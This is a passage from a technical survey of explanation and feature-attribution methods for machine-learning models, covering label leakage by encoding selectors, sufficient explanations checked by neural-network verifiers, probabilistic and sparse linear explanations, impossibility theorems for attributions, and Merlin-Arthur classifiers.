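Under EVAL-X, the encoding method scores higher than both non-encoding methods that select one feature, and no method limited to one feature scores higher than the encoding method. A size penalty has the same effect as a limit. For λ between about 0.12 and 0.25, every selector that maximises the ideal REAL-X objective hides c and encodes.

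Training can find this solution. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in simulated data like this, its selections matched the encoding method's on at least 80 per cent of inputs. In their image task, a colour patch decides which of two animal pictures sets the label. REAL-X could keep only one patch, and on every image it kept the picture that set the label and hid the colour. These results are compatible with Jethani and colleagues' tests, in which REAL-X always selected x11, because those tests set no limit on the number of features and used a λ of only 0.05 or 0.1.

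Puli and colleagues' theorem about STRIPE-X guarantees less than their definition of strong detection requires. For any encoding method and any non-encoding one, there is some α* such that STRIPE-X ranks the two correctly whenever α is above α*. In the proof, α* is the full input's information about the label divided by the encoding method's average mutual information, so the less a method encodes, the larger α has to be. If the inputs include a continuous feature, a method can encode on an arbitrarily small share of them, so no fixed α works for every method.

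Suppose a method shows c and the bit c points to on 99 per cent of inputs, but hides c on the other 1 per cent, which it selects using an irrelevant continuous feature. At α = 20 its penalty is about 0.0001, so it easily beats the method that always keeps a. This failure is fairly harmless because the method misleads so rarely.

STRIPE-X can also detect encoding. A method that does not encode never scores below −H(y), which is −0.69 for a label with two equally likely values. If the estimates are exact, a score below this bound therefore proves that the method encodes, but a higher score does not show whether it does.

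Puli and colleagues used this test on explanations written by Llama 3, a language model. Each review gave one adjective for the day and another for the film, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked the model for the sentiment and for all the words it had based its choice on. Its explanations scored −2.78. More than 70 per cent of them included the adjective that described the film but left out the final sentence, which determined whether the adjectives were swapped.

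All these results assume exact probabilities, but a trained q only approximates them. Puli and colleagues give an extreme example in which x1 and x4 are noise, but a badly trained q predicts 1 whenever it receives only x1 and 0 whenever it receives only x4. A method that keeps x1 when the answer is 1 and x4 when it is 0 then gets a perfect EVAL-X score. REAL-X trains its selector against q's actual outputs, so training rewards the selector for exploiting errors like these, and it has 2^d masks in which to find them.

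### Explanations chosen for a given class

The selectors discussed so far read only the input. Many popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, also take a class named by the user and score features as evidence for or against it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls these methods class-dependent. It proves that if the named class is the true label, they can cause label leakage, where the top-scoring features predict the label better than all the features together.

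The three-bit example shows how this happens if nobody records c. When a and b differ, together they give each label a probability of 1/2. A class-dependent method, which is given the label, can show the bit that equals the label and hide the other. The visible bit alone gives the correct label a probability of 0.7. Over all inputs, the average log-probability of the correct label is −0.40 with one bit chosen this way and −0.51 with both bits. The ideal EVAL-X predictor would give these same figures, so coin-toss masks do not help.

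Leakage of this kind can't occur if the method uses only x to choose features. For a given x, the choice of S is then the same whatever the label is. Averaged over the possible labels, log P(y | x_S) can't exceed log P(y | x), because the gap between the two averages is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Using the model's predicted class instead of the true label meets this condition, since x determines the prediction.

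However, the explanation can still overstate the evidence for the predicted class. If the model predicts 1 when a = 1 and b = 0, a method that shows only a makes a class with a 50 per cent probability appear 70 per cent likely. In Jethani and colleagues' clinical example, a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 52 per cent, and the highlighted notes omit the evidence for survival.

Their remedy is to use what they call distribution-aware methods, which prefer explanations that keep the whole label distribution close to P(y | x), as measured by a divergence such as KL. REAL-X is distribution-aware because its log-probability, averaged over the labels, equals the negative of this KL divergence plus a constant. For a = 1 and b = 0, showing only one bit would move the distribution away from 50–50, so showing both scores better unless the size penalty is too high.

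On heart recordings, retinal images and discharge summaries, many class-dependent methods that were given the true label selected a few features that predicted it better than all the features did. Two distribution-aware methods also did this, by a small margin and on one dataset each. The theorem rules this out when the probabilities are exact, so their margin gives a rough idea of the evaluation model's error. The class-dependent methods had larger margins, which suggests that most of their improvement was leakage.

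Class-dependent methods remain useful when the user wants to explain the same class for every input. For example, a chemist might ask which parts of each molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing. Because the class is the same for every molecule, it carries no information about any particular molecule's label.

### Filling the gaps with resampled values

Hide&Seek trains its selector and predictor together, but replaces removed features with random values instead of a marker. Ellinson and colleagues claim that leakage is "theoretically impossible" if the mask is hard and the replacements come from the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones. If Z is the input that the predictor receives, their argument is that

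p(Z) = p(X_S) · p(X_rest | X_S) = p(X).

The predictor's inputs then have the same distribution as real data, so it cannot distinguish replaced features from original ones.

This calculation treats S as fixed, but a selector chooses S after reading x, so the values it keeps need not follow their usual distribution. Ellinson and colleagues make a similar point about knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that can be swapped for the originals without changing the joint distribution. They note that this property fails when the choice of features depends on the data, but they do not apply the objection to their own argument.

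Even when p(Z) equals p(X), the label can leak. For example, let x1 and x3 be independent fair bits, and let the label be x1. The selector always removes x1 and keeps x3 only when x3 equals the label.

| Label (x1) | x3 | Is x3 kept? | Value the predictor receives for x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |

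The predictor receives two independent fair bits, as in the data, but the value it receives for x3 equals the label three quarters of the time, whereas the original x3 equals it only half the time. The predictor can use this difference without information about which values are replacements. Z only has to be related to the label in a way that X is not, and the selector can create such a relation by keeping values that match the label and discarding the rest. With nine irrelevant bits in place of one, a majority vote would give the correct label 95 per cent of the time.

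The loss can also reward such a code. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of four fair bits are 1, and each kept feature adds 0.2 to the loss. Keeping all four bits allows perfect prediction and gives a loss of 0.80. Keeping nothing gives 0.69. Using a single irrelevant bit as in the table gives a cross-entropy of 0.56 plus an average size penalty of 0.10, or 0.66. The code therefore has a lower loss than the correct explanation, although it includes none of the bits that determine the label. Training the predictor on coin-toss masks, as REAL-X does, would remove this reward, but Hide&Seek would then no longer train the two networks under a single objective.

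Hide&Seek as implemented relaxes the idealised method in two ways. First, it draws each replacement from that feature's own distribution, ignoring the other features. This changes nothing when features are independent, so the code in the table still works. When features are correlated, it gives the selector another way to encode the answer. For example, if two features are always equal in the data, a mismatch shows that the method replaced one of them, and the selector can make mismatches occur in only one class. Ellinson and colleagues argue that such a code is hard to learn because the predictor must first know the joint distribution. Their argument is reasonable for complicated dependencies, but less so for a pair of duplicates.

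The other relaxation is a soft mask. For each feature, the predictor receives m·x + (1 − m)·x̂, where x̂ is the replacement and m is a number between 0 and 1. If the feature is binary and x differs from x̂, the result is m or 1 − m, which reveals the mask value. The selector could set m = 0.01 for one class and m = 0.02 for the other. With ten independent fair bits, at least one differs from its replacement 99.9 per cent of the time, so the predictor can almost always recover the class. The total mask is at most 0.2, so the size penalty is tiny. Hide&Seek reports a feature as important only when its mask is above 0.5, so the explanation would be empty.

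A real network might have difficulty distinguishing 0.01 from 0.02, and Ellinson and colleagues' experiments show no sign of these codes. Hide&Seek found the switch feature at least 99.4 per cent of the time at every level of correlation they tested. But those tests used Gaussian features, and a mixture of two Gaussian values does not reveal m in the same way.

Hide&Seek's training schedule may also help. The penalty per selected feature starts near zero and grows with the square of the number of training passes, so the predictor can learn from the real values before a code would reduce the penalty much. Hide&Seek may therefore avoid leakage in practice, but the conditional-sampling argument does not explain why.

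### When the data cannot identify the feature

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X cannot rule out proxy features. Suppose the model computes x1 OR NOT x2, and x3 equals x1 throughout the data. Then {x3} gets the same EVAL-X score as {x1}, although the model ignores x3. STRIPE-X adds no penalty either, because an explanation that selects x3 for every input does not encode the answer in its selection.

Any score that depends only on the data and the model's outputs on it has this problem. Let g be a second model that computes x3 OR NOT x2. g and the original model agree on every input in the data, so any such score gives {x3} the same value for both. But {x3} is right for g and wrong for the original model, so the score must be misleading about one of them.

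The proxy can even score better than the correct explanation. Suppose the data also contain a feature x4 that always equals the model's output, such as a doctor's written conclusion that matches what the model computes from two measurements. When the output is 0, the correct explanation needs both x1 and x2 and has a penalty of 2λ, while {x4} predicts the output just as well with a penalty of λ.

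In theory, an imperfect proxy scores lower than the real feature, but the gap may be small. If the model returned x1, and x3 matched x1 on 99 per cent of inputs, {x1} would score only 0.056 higher than {x3} in average log-probability. A small error in q, or a slightly longer explanation, could reverse the ranking.

Whether {x3} is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. Researchers often describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease has no reason to prefer x1 to x3. Someone who wants to change the model's decision has reason to prefer x1, because changing x3 alone has no effect. An auditor checking for the use of a protected attribute also needs to know which of two matching columns the model uses.

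Puli and colleagues use the recorded labels to explain the data, and labels drawn from the model's own predictions to explain a model. The labels must come from the model in the second case, because otherwise the score would also reward features that predict the model's mistakes. But the inputs come from the data distribution in both cases, so x3 always matches x1. To find out which one the model uses, someone has to run it on inputs from outside the data where x1 and x3 differ.

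## Theorems that rule out unused features by testing every completion

One way to distinguish a feature the model uses from its proxy is to ignore the data distribution and test every allowed combination of values for the features left out of the explanation. A minimal explanation that passes this test contains no unused features, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### Sufficient explanations

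Let x be the input to explain, S a set of its features, and D the set of inputs we allow. A completion of S is any input z in D that agrees with x on the features in S. The set S is a *sufficient explanation* if f(z) = f(x) for every completion z. Researchers from logic call this an abductive explanation.

The full set of features is always sufficient because its only completion is x itself, so a useful explanation must also be small. A sufficient explanation is *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of it is sufficient, and *smallest* (or cardinally minimal) if no sufficient explanation has fewer features. Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal, but the reverse is false. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1), both {x1} and {x2, x3} are subset-minimal, but only {x1} is smallest.

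The function x1 OR NOT x2 ignores x3. At the input (1,1,1), the set {x1} passes because x1 = 1 makes the output 1 on all four completions. The set {x3} fails because the output is 0 on the completion (0,1,1). Every other set without x1 fails on the same completion, so {x1} is the only subset-minimal explanation. Masking with zeros let {x3} tie with {x1} because it tested only one completion of {x3}, (0,0,1), where the output is 1.

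The test also rejects the selector's code that kept x3 whenever the output was 0. At (0,1,1), for example, {x3} fails because the completion (1,1,1) changes the output from 0 to 1. The only subset-minimal explanation at that input is {x1, x2}.

### The exclusion proof

**Claim.** If D allows every combination of feature values, a subset-minimal sufficient explanation contains no unused feature.

**Proof.** Let S be subset-minimal and let i be any feature in S. Without i, the set is no longer sufficient, so some completion z of the smaller set has f(z) ≠ f(x). Let z′ be z with feature i set to its value in x. Then z′ agrees with x on all of S, so f(z′) = f(x). Since z and z′ differ only in feature i but give different outputs, f uses i.

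The proof supports each feature it keeps with two inputs that anyone can run through the model. For x1 in the example, these are (0,1,1) and (1,1,1).

This shows that the model uses the feature on some input, but not necessarily that it relies on the feature for the output being explained. For example, a program can compute x1 OR x2 by reading x1 first and reading x2 only if x1 is 0. At (1,1), {x2} is a smallest sufficient explanation, even though the program never reads x2. The network x1 + max(0, x2 − x1) computes the same function, and its only hidden unit, through which x2 enters, outputs 0 at (1,1). Testing completions therefore shows which features the function depends on, but when two features are each sufficient for an output, it can't show which one the network used.

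Which features an explanation must include also depends on D. If D allows only the values 0 and 1, the function from the half-weight example, x1 + max(0, 1 − 4|x3 − 1/2|), does not depend on x3, so {x1} is sufficient at (1,1). If D also allows every value between 0 and 1, setting x3 to 1/2 changes the output to 2, so the explanation must include x3 even though no actual input has x3 = 1/2.

### Removing features one at a time

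Most methods find a subset-minimal explanation by remove-and-verify:

1. Start with S equal to all the features.
2. Take the next feature i in some chosen order.
3. Ask a verifier whether S without i is still sufficient.
4. If it is, remove i for good. Otherwise keep it.
5. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

In the example, the method tries to remove x1, finds that the completion (0,1,1) changes the prediction, and keeps x1. It then removes x2 and x3 and returns {x1}. One pass is enough because removing features only adds completions, so if x1 was necessary while x2 and x3 were fixed, it is still necessary once they are free.

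The order in which a method tries to remove features affects the explanation it returns. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1), a method that starts with x1 can remove it, because x2 and x3 still fix the output at 1. It must then keep both x2 and x3, although x1 alone would have been enough. With more features joined by AND in the bracket, the result could be many times longer than the smallest explanation.

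The verifier has to prove a statement about every completion, and there may be infinitely many. A common technique is branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds on the output over all completions. If these are inconclusive, it picks a ReLU unit, splits the problem into cases where the unit is on or off, and computes new bounds for each case. Meanwhile, it searches for a completion that changes the label. The extension sufficiency test, by contrast, tried 50 changed graphs and could miss one that changes the label.

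### How hard the problem is

Each query to the verifier is NP-hard for neural networks, so known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Remove-and-verify needs one query per feature. Finding a smallest explanation is harder still, because there are exponentially many candidate sets of features, and a set qualifies only if it preserves the prediction under all of exponentially many completions. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) notes that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general networks. Under standard assumptions, even an algorithm with a perfect verifier could not solve it in a polynomial number of queries.

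Additive models escape this. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d),

with output 1 when F(x) is at least 0. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, measure how far each feature alone could push the score towards the other label. Because the effects add, a set of features is safe to free exactly when its worst pushes together leave the score on the same side of the threshold. So the method frees the features with the smallest pushes first.

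Suppose the score is 1.0 and the worst pushes are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Freeing the first four features lowers the score by at most 0.9, so the last feature alone is sufficient. Remove-and-verify could instead free the last feature first, and it would then have to keep the three with pushes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Once the features are in order, a binary search finds the cut-off with a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of d. Refaeli and colleagues describe the method as linear in d, presumably because they count the work of ordering the features. Bassan and colleagues also show why people should not interpret such models from their plots alone. On a credit dataset, one feature seemed to guarantee a positive decision, but small changes in either of two others could reverse it.

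Additive models cannot represent interactions between features. Refaeli and colleagues allow components that depend on several features, and prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard again even when the number of features per component stays below a fixed constant. One of their remedies is *strong sufficiency*, which allows a free feature to take different values in different components. Any explanation that holds under this condition also holds for ordinary completions. They report that their methods gave much smaller explanations than earlier algorithms on nine benchmarks, often in less time.

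Strong sufficiency does let unused features back in, however. Take

F(x) = (x1 + x2) + (−x2) − 1/2,

where the brackets mark two components and both features are 0 or 1. The x2 terms cancel, so x2 is unused, and {x1} is sufficient at (1,1). But if the first component sets x2 to 0 and the second sets it to 1, the score falls from 1/2 to −1/2. The smallest strongly sufficient explanation is therefore {x1, x2}. Exact cancellation should be rare in a trained model, though partial cancellation could inflate explanations in the same way.

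### Sizes and run times

For ordinary networks, the recent gains come from verification that takes less computation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds, which enclose the network's output between two linear functions of the input. From these bounds, it calculates how much each feature could contribute to a change of label, and it can free many features at once if their combined worst contribution is small enough. Testing features separately would not justify freeing them together. For x1 OR x2 at (1,1), freeing either feature alone keeps the label, but freeing both can change it.

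After each batch, FAME recomputes the bounds on a tighter set of possible changes, which often lets it free more features. The table compares FAME with VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact solver. Each cell gives the average number of features kept and the time per explanation.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME, linear bounds only | FAME, then exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
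| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME's explanations were smaller than VERIX+'s on three of the four networks. On the convolutional network for signs, FAME's linear bounds alone gave a smaller explanation than VERIX+'s subset-minimal one, which is possible because a subset-minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. The best result in the table still keeps 114 of a digit's 784 pixels, and the networks are small, with only 20 hidden units in the fully connected ones.

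Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on a small residual network for 1,024-pixel colour photographs, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of batch freeing removed only 5.5 pixels on average, while repeated rounds removed 476 in about 32 minutes per image. They report that the full pipeline removed 241, although it adds a further removal step and so should remove at least as many as the repeated rounds. They do not explain the difference, which might come from averaging over different images.

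*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that tests features in large batches and halves the batches that fail. Once a single feature fails, it switches to testing one at a time. It also reuses case splits from earlier questions and starts each search for a counterexample near the closest miss from the previous search. On a digit network with 20 ReLU units, FaVeX took 21 seconds to find an explanation of 71 pixels, compared with 183 seconds for testing every feature in turn. On the paper's largest network, which has about 230,000 ReLU units and 17 million parameters, FaVeX took over an hour per image, even though the network had been trained to be easy to verify.

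### Restricting the changes to a neighbourhood

All these image results depend on a relaxation in which the pixels outside the explanation can vary only within a small distance ε of their original values. In the FAME experiments, ε was 0.05 for digits, so a black pixel could become slightly grey but never white.

The exclusion proof still holds, because changing a feature back to its original value only brings the input closer to x, so the explanation contains no unused features. But under the relaxation, it can omit features the model does use. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who earns at least £30,000 and is at least 25 years old, and an applicant earns £90,000 and is 26. If each value may vary by up to 10 per cent, only age can change the decision, and the smallest explanation is {age}. Over the full range of values, it would include income too.

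If no change within the neighbourhood alters the label, the smallest explanation is empty. Boumazouza and colleagues left such images out of their averages. An explanation computed over a small neighbourhood shows which pixels must stay fixed to keep slight noise from changing the label, but someone who asks why the network classified an image as a 7 probably wants to know more.

### Verifiers that give up

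An incomplete verifier never certifies a false claim, but it sometimes fails to certify a true one. When that happens during remove-and-verify, the feature stays in the explanation. The explanation is still sufficient, but the proof that it excludes unused features no longer applies, because that proof requires a completion that changes the output and the verifier has not found one.

An unused feature can stay in an explanation because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Suppose a network has hidden units max(0, x1 + x2) and max(0, x2), and outputs the first minus the second minus 1/2. With x1 fixed at 1, the x2 terms cancel and the output is 1/2 for every x2 between 0 and 1. A crude verifier that tracks only the range of each unit finds that the first lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. It therefore computes a lower bound of −1/2 on the output, and x2 stays in the explanation.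 Linear bounds do better here because they capture that both units rise with x2, but they become looser in deeper networks and lead to similar mistakes.

The final column of the FAME table indicates how many features this leaves behind. Exact removal took an average of 0.7 pixels out of the explanations for the fully connected digit network and 8.6 out of those for the convolutional one. Boumazouza and colleagues' worst-case estimates of the excess were much higher, at 44 and 104. The networks may still use the removed pixels, since a feature can be unnecessary in one explanation but matter on other inputs. The number is unknown for the residual network because exact removal was impossible.

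A time limit makes a complete verifier incomplete. De Palma and colleagues limited theirs to 60 seconds per question on their larger networks. When the verifier times out on a feature, the standard method keeps that feature and holds it fixed in later questions. Their alternative produces a *verifier-optimal* explanation by marking the feature as unknown and letting it vary in later questions, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The table gives averages per image, over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger.

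| Network and data | Method | Pixels kept | With a counterexample | Unknown | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 units, digits | standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 |
| | verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 |
| 25,000 units, photographs | standard | 461 | 0 | 461 | 150 |
| | verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 252 | 19 |
| 230,000 units, digits | standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 239 |
| | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 |
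| 230,000 units, photographs | standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 425 |
| | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 266 | 109 |

The verifier found no counterexample for any pixel that the standard method kept. All 452 pixels in the larger digit network's explanation were kept because the verifier ran out of time, so the method doesn't prove that the network uses any of them.

The verifier-optimal method finds counterexamples, but they don't always prove that the network uses the pixel being tested. Suppose the method frees pixel i along with the unknown pixels and finds an input z with a different label. Changing i back to its original value gives an input z′ in which the unknown pixels still differ from the original. The verifier could not settle whether changing those pixels alone can change the label, so z′ may also have a different label. If it does, z does not show whether the network uses i.

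If the network were run once on z′ and returned the original label, this would prove that it uses pixel i, because z and z′ differ only in that pixel. FaVeX's restricted search starts from an earlier near miss and changes only the newly freed pixel, so it produces such a pair automatically when the starting point still has the original label and changing the pixel changes the label.

### Accepting a high probability instead of certainty

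Sufficient explanations are often too long to read. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) illustrate this with a loan approval that needs six conditions to guarantee the decision. Two of them, on income and debt, might be enough for 98 per cent of the applicants who meet them. A probabilistic explanation therefore requires only

P( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ τ,

where z comes from a chosen distribution and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. Koriche and colleagues call the chance of a different output the *relevance error*. The table gives the probability of keeping the output for x1 OR NOT x2 at (1,1,1).

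| Kept | Passes on every completion? | Probability, independent fair bits | Probability, x3 always equal to x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| x1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x3 | no | 3/4 | 1 |

With independent bits and a threshold of 0.7, {x3} passes, but so does the empty set, so {x3} is not minimal. In general, if the features are independent, fixing an unused feature never changes the probability, so an explanation that passes still passes without it. A subset-minimal explanation therefore still contains no unused features, although it may be empty.

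Methods that minimise the relevance error under a size limit lack this protection. With a limit of two features, {x1} and {x1, x3} both have zero error, so the objective does not favour the smaller set.

Remove-and-verify also loses its guarantee, because fixing more features can now lower the probability. Fixing x2 alone, for example, lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. At a threshold of 0.7, a method that tests x1 first keeps it, because fixing only x2 and x3 gives a probability of 1/2. The method then removes x2 and x3 and returns {x1}, although the empty set would have passed. In this example, the result has only one extra feature, which a second pass would remove.

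The problem is worse when features are correlated. If x3 always equals x1, fixing x3 alone preserves the output with probability 1. The empty set preserves it with probability only 3/4, so at any threshold above 3/4, {x3} is subset-minimal and also a smallest explanation. If x3 matches x1 only 99 per cent of the time, {x3} still preserves the output with probability 0.995 and passes at a threshold of 0.99. Testing every combination would reject {x3} because the rare input (0,1,1) changes the output.

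Restricting D to realistic inputs has the same effect without any probabilities. If D contains only inputs with x1 = x3, then {x3} is a smallest sufficient explanation. The exclusion proof fails at the step that changes x3 back to 1 in the completion (0,1,0), because the result, (0,1,1), is not in D. Excluding proxies therefore requires testing the model on feature combinations that never occur in the data, which conflicts with keeping it on familiar inputs.

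A probability threshold doesn't make the problem easier to solve either. Koriche and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a small enough explanation exists is NPᴾᴾ-hard for neural networks, since checking even one candidate means counting completions. Finding an explanation within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size is also NP-hard, for any α above 0. Returning all d features gives an explanation at most d times the smallest size, so no efficient method can guarantee much better in the worst case.

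### Sparse linear explanations

Koriche and colleagues propose explanations that also show the direction and strength of each feature's effect. They encode every feature as +1 or −1 and look for a list of weights w, with at most k nonzero entries, such that w·x exactly equals the model's output f(x). In one of their examples, a borrower's interest rate of 8 per cent is the sum of −3 percentage points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history.

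The relevance error of w is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over inputs for which w·z = w·x. Minimising it is again NPᴾᴾ-hard for neural networks. They therefore minimise the *fidelity error* instead, which is the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over all sampled inputs. The samples cluster around x, with a probability proportional to e^(−σ) for each feature that differs. They prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

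For seven features, the factor is 128 at σ = 0 and about 1.4 at σ = 3, so the bound is informative only when the explanation covers a fairly small neighbourhood.

An unused feature can still produce a low fidelity error. The table gives both errors for x1 OR NOT x2 at the input where all three features are +1, with σ = 0. True is encoded as +1 and false as −1.

| Weights on x1, x2, x3 | Relevance error | Fidelity error |
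|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 0 | 0.22 |

If the limit is one feature, both errors are lowest for x1. If the limit is two, the last row has the lowest fidelity error of all, but it gives a quarter of the credit to x3. This happens because matching the output at x requires the weights to add up to 1. The weight on x1 that best fits the other inputs is only 1/2, and the formula has no constant term to make up the difference. Part of the remainder goes to x3, which worsens the fit less than giving it to x2 would.

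The weight on x3 is 1/(2(1 + e^σ)), so clustering the samples more closely reduces it, but never to zero. At σ = 3 it is 0.024, small enough for a reader to disregard. The relevance error is zero with or without x3, so it cannot be used to correct the mistake.

In experiments, Koriche and colleagues' methods achieved a lower relevance error than LIME, which fits a local linear model without requiring it to match the output at x. That comparison measures how well the explanations predict the output, not whether they avoid unused features.

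### What additive attributions cannot reveal

Many widely used methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, also assign numbers to features without limiting how many receive one. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all possible orderings of the features. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's derivatives along a straight line from a baseline to x. Both are *complete*, meaning that the numbers sum to the difference between the model's outputs at x and at the baseline. Both are also *linear*, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the two models' attributions.

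Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that methods with both of these properties can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. Three single-feature models show how this happens when the input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
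| x | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x up to 3/4, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x up to 1/2, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in every row, but a small decrease in the feature lowers the first model's output, raises the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. Anyone who sees only the attribution must give the same answer for all three models. If the model is equally likely to be the first or the second, their answer to whether the output would fall or rise is right half the time.

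The same trick works with many features. Suppose we add to any model a function of one feature that is zero at the baseline and at x but not around them. SHAP with a fixed baseline and Integrated Gradients both attribute zero to this function. Because both methods are linear, the model's attributions stay the same, although the model may now behave quite differently near x.

The theorems assume a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* calls this requirement moderate and says that neural networks easily meet it. Linear models don't meet it, and their attributions do determine how the output responds to a change. The theorems also don't cover infinitesimal changes, which the derivative at x describes directly.

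The paper applies the theorems to finding spurious features, in the older sense of features that a model should not depend on. Integrated Gradients, and SHAP with a fixed baseline, always give an unused feature an attribution of zero, so the model must use any feature with a nonzero attribution somewhere, but it may also use features whose attribution is zero. For example, x gets an attribution of zero in the function 4x(1 − x) at x = 1 with baseline 0, although the output changes with x between those points. An auditor could therefore be wrong to clear a protected attribute because its attribution was zero.

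Defenders of these methods can reasonably reply that an attribution divides up the difference between two outputs, and that completeness is exactly the right requirement for that purpose, whatever the model does nearby. They can also reasonably reply that the theorems concern what can happen in a flexible class of models, not how often trained networks bend sharply enough to mislead anyone. Neither reply helps someone who uses attributions to predict how changing the input would change the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the table, a single run at 0.9 distinguishes all three models.

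Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that the order of a strongly correlated pair amounts to a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. This should make the ranking more stable, but the average describes the ensemble, and the one network a bank has deployed may use only one feature of the pair. They also checked 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but not that their definition of a faithful ranking is the one an auditor needs.

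## Guarantees against an adversary, and guarantees for parts inside the network

Testing every completion of an explanation requires a verifier, and verifiers work only on small networks. Training an opponent to search for evidence against the explanation takes less computation. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use such an opponent in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* to stop a selector and a classifier from learning a shared code. They also prove a lower bound on how informative the selected features are about the class.

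### Two selectors and a classifier that may abstain

The names come from a protocol in complexity theory, in which a powerful prover called Merlin tries to convince a limited verifier called Arthur. Here Arthur is a classifier that receives only a few features of each input. Merlin and Morgana are selectors that pick these features from the same input, Merlin to lead Arthur to the correct class and Morgana to lead it to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them picked the features, and it can answer "don't know".

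For a task with two classes, two error rates describe the result. Each is the rate in whichever class does worse.

- ε_c is the share of inputs on which Arthur fails to give the correct class when Merlin selects. Completeness is 1 − ε_c.
- ε_s is the share of inputs on which Arthur gives the wrong class when Morgana selects. Soundness is 1 − ε_s, and a "don't know" does not count against it.

In the code for the red and blue graphs, the violet node stands for a blue majority (label 1) and the green node for label 0. If Merlin and Arthur use this code, completeness is perfect. But Morgana can show the green node when blue leads and the violet node otherwise. Every graph contains both nodes, so Morgana always succeeds and soundness is zero. Arthur can only prevent this by answering "don't know" to both nodes, and then showing them no longer helps Merlin. The same argument applies to any code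 built on an anchor set.

Morgana cannot exploit a better selection. Suppose the red and blue nodes in every graph total eight. Merlin can show five blue nodes when blue nodes outnumber red ones, and four red nodes otherwise. No graph labelled 0 has five blue nodes, and no graph labelled 1 has four red ones, so Morgana has nothing misleading to show and both error rates are zero. No such selection exists if Merlin may show only one node.

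### How much the shown features reveal

The bound concerns average precision. To measure it, we draw an input, let Merlin select features from it, and then draw a second input at random from all those that contain the same features. The precision is the probability that the two inputs belong to the same class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)),

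where B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The number α measures Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's, and κ measures a property of the data called asymmetric feature correlation. A bound on precision also gives a bound on mutual information. With two equally common classes, the features carry at least 1 − H(p) bits about the class on average, where p is a guaranteed precision of at least one half and H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

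The table gives the guarantee when both error rates are 5 per cent and the classes are equally common.

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.31 bits |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.03 bits |

Once κ/α reaches about 16, the guarantee falls below one half, which is no better than guessing. So the measurable error rates mean little without some idea of κ and α.

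For the green-violet code, both numbers are 1. With ε_c = 0 and ε_s = 1, the bound is one half, which is exactly the precision of a node that appears in every graph.

### Asymmetric feature correlation

The proof first considers all the features that Merlin uses successfully for one class. At least 1 − ε_c of that class contains one or more of these features. At most ε_s of the other class does, because an ideal Morgana could mislead Arthur on any such example by showing him the feature. The features as a group therefore indicate the right class, but a reader sees one selection at a time, and a single feature from the group may give no information about the class.

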